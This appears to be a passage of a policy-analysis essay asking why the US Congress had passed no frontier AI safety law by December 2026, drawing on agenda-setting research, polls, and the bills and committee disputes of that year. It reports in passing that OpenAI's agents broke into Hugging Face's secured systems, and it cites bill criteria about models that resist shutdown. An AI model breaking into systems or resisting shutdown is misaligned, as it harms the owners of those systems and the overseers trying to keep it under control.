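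Business can also push for regulation, as it did in Idaho. In 2019, the state's Republican legislature voted unanimously to let the public inspect the algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. The trade association for bail insurers helped write the law. Its members earn money when defendants need bail, and the algorithms threatened that business. The bill's sponsor first stressed racial bias, but switched to transparency after meeting resistance.

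The pattern fits California, where Newsom accepted disclosure after rejecting heavier duties, but it fits Utah badly. HB 286 was mostly about disclosure, had a Republican sponsor and won unanimous committee support, but still failed. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so they could not observe cases where a party's leaders stopped a bill like HB 286.

Not all Republicans have followed Trump, who called concerns about AI a "hoax" in September 2026. That month, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, called on Congress to create a national framework for AI (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Cox wanted mandatory safety reports and protection for whistleblowers, much as Fiefia had proposed for Utah in January.

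## Whether incidents and public concern move Congress

Cox was appealing to a Congress that had already spent months hearing about AI risk. Awareness rose sharply in 2026, while the House and Senate kept the same rules and nearly all the same members. If lack of awareness had been the main obstacle, Congress should have begun to pass safety laws. It had passed none by early December, though political scientists who study agenda-setting would not necessarily have expected one so soon.

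### How a problem becomes a priority

In the late 1970s, John Kingdon carried out 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three "streams" that mostly run separately. The first is problems that officials have noticed. The second is proposals, which specialists often develop years before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A law becomes possible when someone brings the three together during a "policy window", which may close within weeks.

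The American drug law of 1962 shows how a scandal can give Congress a reason to pass a proposal that already exists. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing a bill on drug companies for more than a year when newspapers reported that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. President Kennedy signed the law within three months. It required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe.

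In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy on most subjects hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal in a short time. Congress can attend to only a few subjects at once, so it leaves the rest to small groups of specialists who tend to agree with one another. Change comes when outsiders redefine the subject and take it to new committees, courts or state governments.

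Their best-known example is nuclear power. A single joint committee of Congress promoted it from 1946, when most people associated it with progress. In the 1970s, opponents drew attention to its dangers and found allies elsewhere in government, and Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so people can wrongly credit a famous accident with a change that began earlier.

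In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events such as earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that a disaster has more effect when an organised group is ready to use it. In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had been trying to agree on an oil spill law since the 1970s, and one of the main obstacles was disagreement over whether it should override stricter state laws. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill and let the state laws stand. Members of Congress already understood oil spills before 1989, but the disaster made it harder for them to keep blocking a law.

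### The events of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | Members of both parties discuss their fears at a House roundtable |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Senator Josh Hawley plans an investigation, announced in September |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns of human extinction | Three senators negotiate a safety bill |
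| 29 September | Trump and six executives sign the voluntary accord | The Senate talks have stalled |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Representative Lori Trahan rewrites the FRONTIER Act |

Some members at the April roundtable already took the danger seriously. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible guardrails before it was too late. Another briefing would not have answered Frost's complaint, which was about Congress itself. Other members asked about deepfake pornography, AI's energy use and how to attract AI companies to their districts, so even in a meeting about AI, members divided their attention between catastrophic risk and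 other issues.

The attack on Hugging Face fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event fairly well, since it was sudden and pointed to greater harm in future. But it injured nobody, and most voters had probably never heard of the company. It also did not produce the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July but had published a draft on 4 June, before the attack.

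In the Senate, a warning from someone who had left the industry may have mattered more than the attack itself. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that people who knew about the talks between Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill. That would resemble ControlAI's experience that parliamentarians want to know who else is worried before they look at the technical case.

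But Coxon cannot have been the only cause. Cruz had cancelled a committee drafting session due before the August recess, and OpenAI was asking congressional offices for mandatory safety rules in the same week as the resignation. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed-door briefing for members of both parties in mid-September. The speakers were to include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Because so much happened within a few days, nobody can say what effect any one of these events had.

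The White House accord let the administration respond without Congress. The executives agreed to measures such as internal and external safety audits, and AP reports that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation. The accord could help a future law by getting companies used to audits, but it could also weaken the case for one, because a senator who does not want to vote can point out that the companies have already promised to act safely.

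### What worried the voters

In the NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Voters gave more weight to the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

An earlier survey of 1,000 American adults gives some idea of how many of these voters had safety in mind. In August 2026, researchers found that 65 per cent opposed building data centres in their communities, and asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. These were the reasons reported in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026):

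| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

If 13 per cent of the exit poll's 56 per cent had also been thinking mainly of distrust in AI, they would be about 7 per cent of all voters. Even that group would include people who distrust the industry for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. But people asked about a data centre will naturally talk about water and noise, so the August survey probably understates how many worry about AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that those voters opposed having a data centre nearby.

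Worry about jobs is not among the reported reasons, but it may explain some of the distrust. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented voters' fears of losing their jobs to AI and of rising energy prices. He said this even though he campaigns on AI safety and had reason to claim that voters were worried about that instead.

A poll of Wisconsin voters before the election found strong opposition to data centres, but the issue ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In an Annenberg survey cited by Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 per cent of Republicans.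 These results suggest that a member of Congress would be unlikely to lose many votes by supporting safety rules, but they don't show that she would lose her seat by opposing them.

Voters took a clearer position on data centres, approving 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting them. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would protect households from the energy costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would also change federal permits for construction, so some senators had other reasons to support it. The vote still suggests that the Senate can act on AI-related legislation when many interests benefit, though no frontier safety bill had reached that stage.

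### Whether Congress follows the public

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Schiff tested whether public attention to AI leads to attention from Congress. He collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress. He counted both sets by week and sorted them by whether they discussed economic innovation, ethics or competition with other countries.

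Members of Congress posted an average of 6.7 tweets about AI a week. In weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, they posted about 1.5 more, a rise of 22 per cent. The effect in the opposite direction was only about 2 per cent. An analysis that used earlier weeks to predict later ones also found that the public led Congress. Public attention explained 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in how much members tweeted about AI.

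| Subject of the tweets | Rise in tweets by Congress when public attention was high | Clear enough to rule out chance? |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22% | Yes |
| Innovation | 20% | Yes |
| Ethics | 13% | No |
| Competition | 4% | No |

Schiff had expected members of Congress to listen to the public most on ethics, where ordinary people have a special stake. He found no clear sign of this, and suggests that politicians may respond only to messages they already find suitable. But the estimated effect for ethics was not much smaller than the one for innovation, and Congress tweeted about ethics only about twice a week, so the data may have been too sparse to show a real effect.

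People who tweet about AI also differ from voters, and many of them were probably enthusiasts or worked in the industry. An event could have prompted both the public and members of Congress to tweet, and Schiff's models did not account for this. An earlier study he cites found that the general public did not lead Congress across 100 policy topics. His result supports the idea that public attention helps put AI on the agenda, but the effect was only one and a half extra tweets a week among more than 500 members. A tweet takes a member almost no effort, so this is weak evidence that public attention leads to legislation.

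The study ended three years before ChatGPT appeared and did not examine catastrophic risk separately. If its pattern still holds, public anger about electricity prices would lead Congress to focus on electricity prices, which is roughly what happened in November.

### The bills Congress had

Congress had no shortage of proposals in 2026. By Segerie's count, only 40 members had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence by July, but over the following months senators and representatives proposed several bills that would restrict frontier developers.

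| Proposal | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require safety plans, incident reports and independent reviews, and allow emergency orders against dangerous models | In a House committee, with Trahan rewriting it |
| Draft by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
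| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut systems down, and let the government order a shutdown after certain catastrophes | Ted Lieu plans to push for it |

Lieu's bill shows how the proposals had changed. In 2024 he wanted to know which specific harm a law was supposed to prevent, and two years later he proposed a specific power for a specific emergency. He may have learned more about AI, or the incidents may have provided examples that nobody could have given him before.

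The Senate draft went further than many would have expected from Republicans. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that developers would have to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could go to federal court to challenge an order blocking its model. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a similar duty.

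Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed over how far the law should go and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats. The dispute about testing could come from technical uncertainty or from unwillingness to give the government more power over companies, and public statements do not show which mattered more.

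Congress also had little time before the election. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the pre-election window was "essentially shut". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. A single senator can block such a request by objecting. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and unlikely to pass in the weeks after it. By 29 September, senators could not be sure of even introducing a bipartisan safety bill before the election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

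The approaching midterms gave both parties reasons to delay. Members wanted to go home and campaign, and Democrats who expected to win could write more of the bill themselves if they waited. This is a guess about their motives, but it would explain why rising concern in September did not speed up the negotiations. In October, three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner introduced their own risk management bill, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

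The ban on superintelligence faces a more basic problem of definition. Its criteria include being able to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already got into a company's secured systems, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how many criteria a model had to meet. A legislator who agrees with the aim might still hesitate over that, which is one way technical complexity could slow action.

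### The price of a federal law

People who agree that AI needs rules have disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that large developers would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the draft's safety rules, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the existing minimum standard into a maximum.

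Suppose researchers discover a new danger in 2028 and California wants to require a test for it. California can add the test if federal law sets a minimum standard, but must wait for Congress if federal law sets a maximum. Companies want a maximum because they would have only one set of rules to follow. They already have to obey California's law, so a federal minimum would add duties without removing any.

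Preemption therefore made the bill more attractive to industry and less attractive to many Democrats. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said in its *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu and the other Democrats who lead the commission argued that the bill did too little, so they evidently already thought AI was important. Disagreement over the terms can stop a bill even when both sides want a law.

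The version introduced in July was narrower and would have barred new state obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November, just over two weeks after the election, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her new version would also add audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. According to Lau and colleagues, she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

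When she changed the preemption clause in November, her party was about to take control of the House, so she no longer needed as many Republican votes there. Nothing about the technology explains the change. People who think complexity serves organised interests could also cite it as evidence, because companies wanted the clause and it became weaker once voters were paying attention. But preemption was already unpopular in Congress when AI was a less prominent issue. In July 2025, well before the incidents of 2026, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

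### Which committee decides

Nearly every committee can claim jurisdiction over some part of AI, which slows large bills. As a single bill, the 269-page June draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If each committee had an 80 per cent chance of approving it, and they decided independently, the chance of all eight approving it would be about 17 per cent.

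Trahan and Obernolte split the draft instead. Eleven bills covering most of it passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went separately to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act. The split kept a dispute over safety from delaying less controversial measures on research and training, but it also meant that support for those measures would no longer help the safety rules pass.

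A special committee on AI might avoid some of this, but it would take power from existing committees. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed one after the election, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both chambers. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz said taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted more detail. Sanders, who had proposed banning superintelligence and also expected to chair a committee, did not immediately endorse the idea either.

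House Democrats had a similar dispute. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader, was open to a select committee with the power to demand documents and testimony, but some incoming chairs lobbied against it. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the Science Committee, listed AI among her priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. A chair can believe that AI is dangerous and still think her own staff should write the law. That may be right, since the existing committees have experience with the agencies that would enforce the law.

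An AI committee could also end up promoting the industry if the companies won over its members. The joint committee on atomic energy concentrated expertise and could act quickly, but it mostly used its position to promote nuclear power. Congress's previous attempt to coordinate its work on AI produced little. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums for senators, with technology executives among the speakers. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the secrecy helped to stall later bills because the public never learned why they were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Both the secrecy and the failed negotiations may have contributed, but senators had already heard a great deal about AI by then.

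Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December 2026. He had not said whether he wanted a new AI committee, and by 4 December Congress had not decided whether to create one. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate incidents quickly. A caucus is easier to create than a committee because it takes no power from existing committee chairs, but it cannot send a bill to the floor.

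### Getting past the Senate and the president

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the new Congress. If they all vote together, they can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they will need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member votes.

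It is unclear whether Trump would veto a safety bill. He has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry, and in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would fit that request poorly, because companies would still have to follow different state laws. A bill with stronger preemption of state laws would please him more but lose Democratic support.

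Enough Republicans might agree to a narrower bill. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, and Hawley and Kennedy have their own proposals. The data centre bill got 73 votes to advance, more than the 67 needed to override a veto, but senators who support lower electricity costs may not support tests that could delay an AI release. Congress could also attach safety rules to a defence or budget bill that the president would find hard to reject.

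In late October, the New York Times reported on Nvidia's links to a customer accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. By the end of November, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill. Members had already written suitable bills, the defence bill was about to come to a vote, and both parties wanted to look tough on China. Members had also written bills on AI safety rules, but the parties did not agree on them in the same way.

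### How much a few months can show

Earlier focusing events led to laws after very different delays:

| Event | Federal law | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Patriot Act | 6 weeks |
| Reports about thalidomide, July 1962 | Drug testing law | 3 months |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts | 8 months |
| Exxon Valdez spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
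| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | No major gun law until 2022 | More than 9 years |

People didn't need technical knowledge to understand the Sandy Hook shooting. In April 2013, 54 senators voted for wider background checks on gun buyers, six fewer than were needed. Awareness and a simple argument are therefore not always enough to make Congress act. The other cases show that even when Congress does act, it sometimes takes longer than five months.

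Suppose there was an even chance that the Hugging Face attack would lead to a safety law within 18 months, and that the law was equally likely to come in any month. If a law was coming, there would still be a 72 per cent chance of seeing none in the first five months. Five months without one should therefore reduce the estimate only a little:

(0.5 × 0.72) ÷ (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 42%

The sequence also fits each of the competing explanations in some way.

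| Explanation | What it predicts when awareness rises | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | More members support binding rules | Members of both parties wrote bills, but disagreed over testing and other details |
| Incentives | Members choose cheap or voluntary steps until votes are at stake | The accord was voluntary, and the Senate talks stalled before the election |
| Complexity serves organised interests | Companies lose influence as voters pay attention | Trahan weakened preemption after the election |
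| Caution is justified | Stronger evidence leads to stronger proposals, after time for drafting | Senators discussed blocking unsafe models two months after the attack |

The main difficulty is that members' understanding of AI and their incentives to act on it increased together. The attack on Hugging Face taught members something about AI and also gave them a reason to worry about being blamed for the next attack. A researcher could separate the two effects better by comparing members. If those who attended Hinton's briefing were later more likely to co-sponsor safety bills than colleagues who had been equally concerned beforehand but did not attend, learning probably mattered. Electoral pressure would be a better explanation if co-sponsors came mostly from places that had voted on data centres.

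Some parts of the record are more informative than the absence of a law. Members who wanted stronger rules opposed the June draft, and the preemption clause changed after an election rather than a discovery. Committee chairs who called for AI rules were reluctant to share control of them. These obstacles affected people who already accepted that something should be done, so they do not show why other members were still unconvinced.

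The new Congress will offer a clearer test. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large AI developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. These measures are fairly easy to explain and face less organised opposition than a ban or a power to block models. If Congress does not pass them in 2027, disputes over preemption and committee control will be more likely causes than ignorance of AI. If it passes them quickly but leaves out mandatory testing, the reason could be the difficulty of designing tests, the cost to developers, or both.
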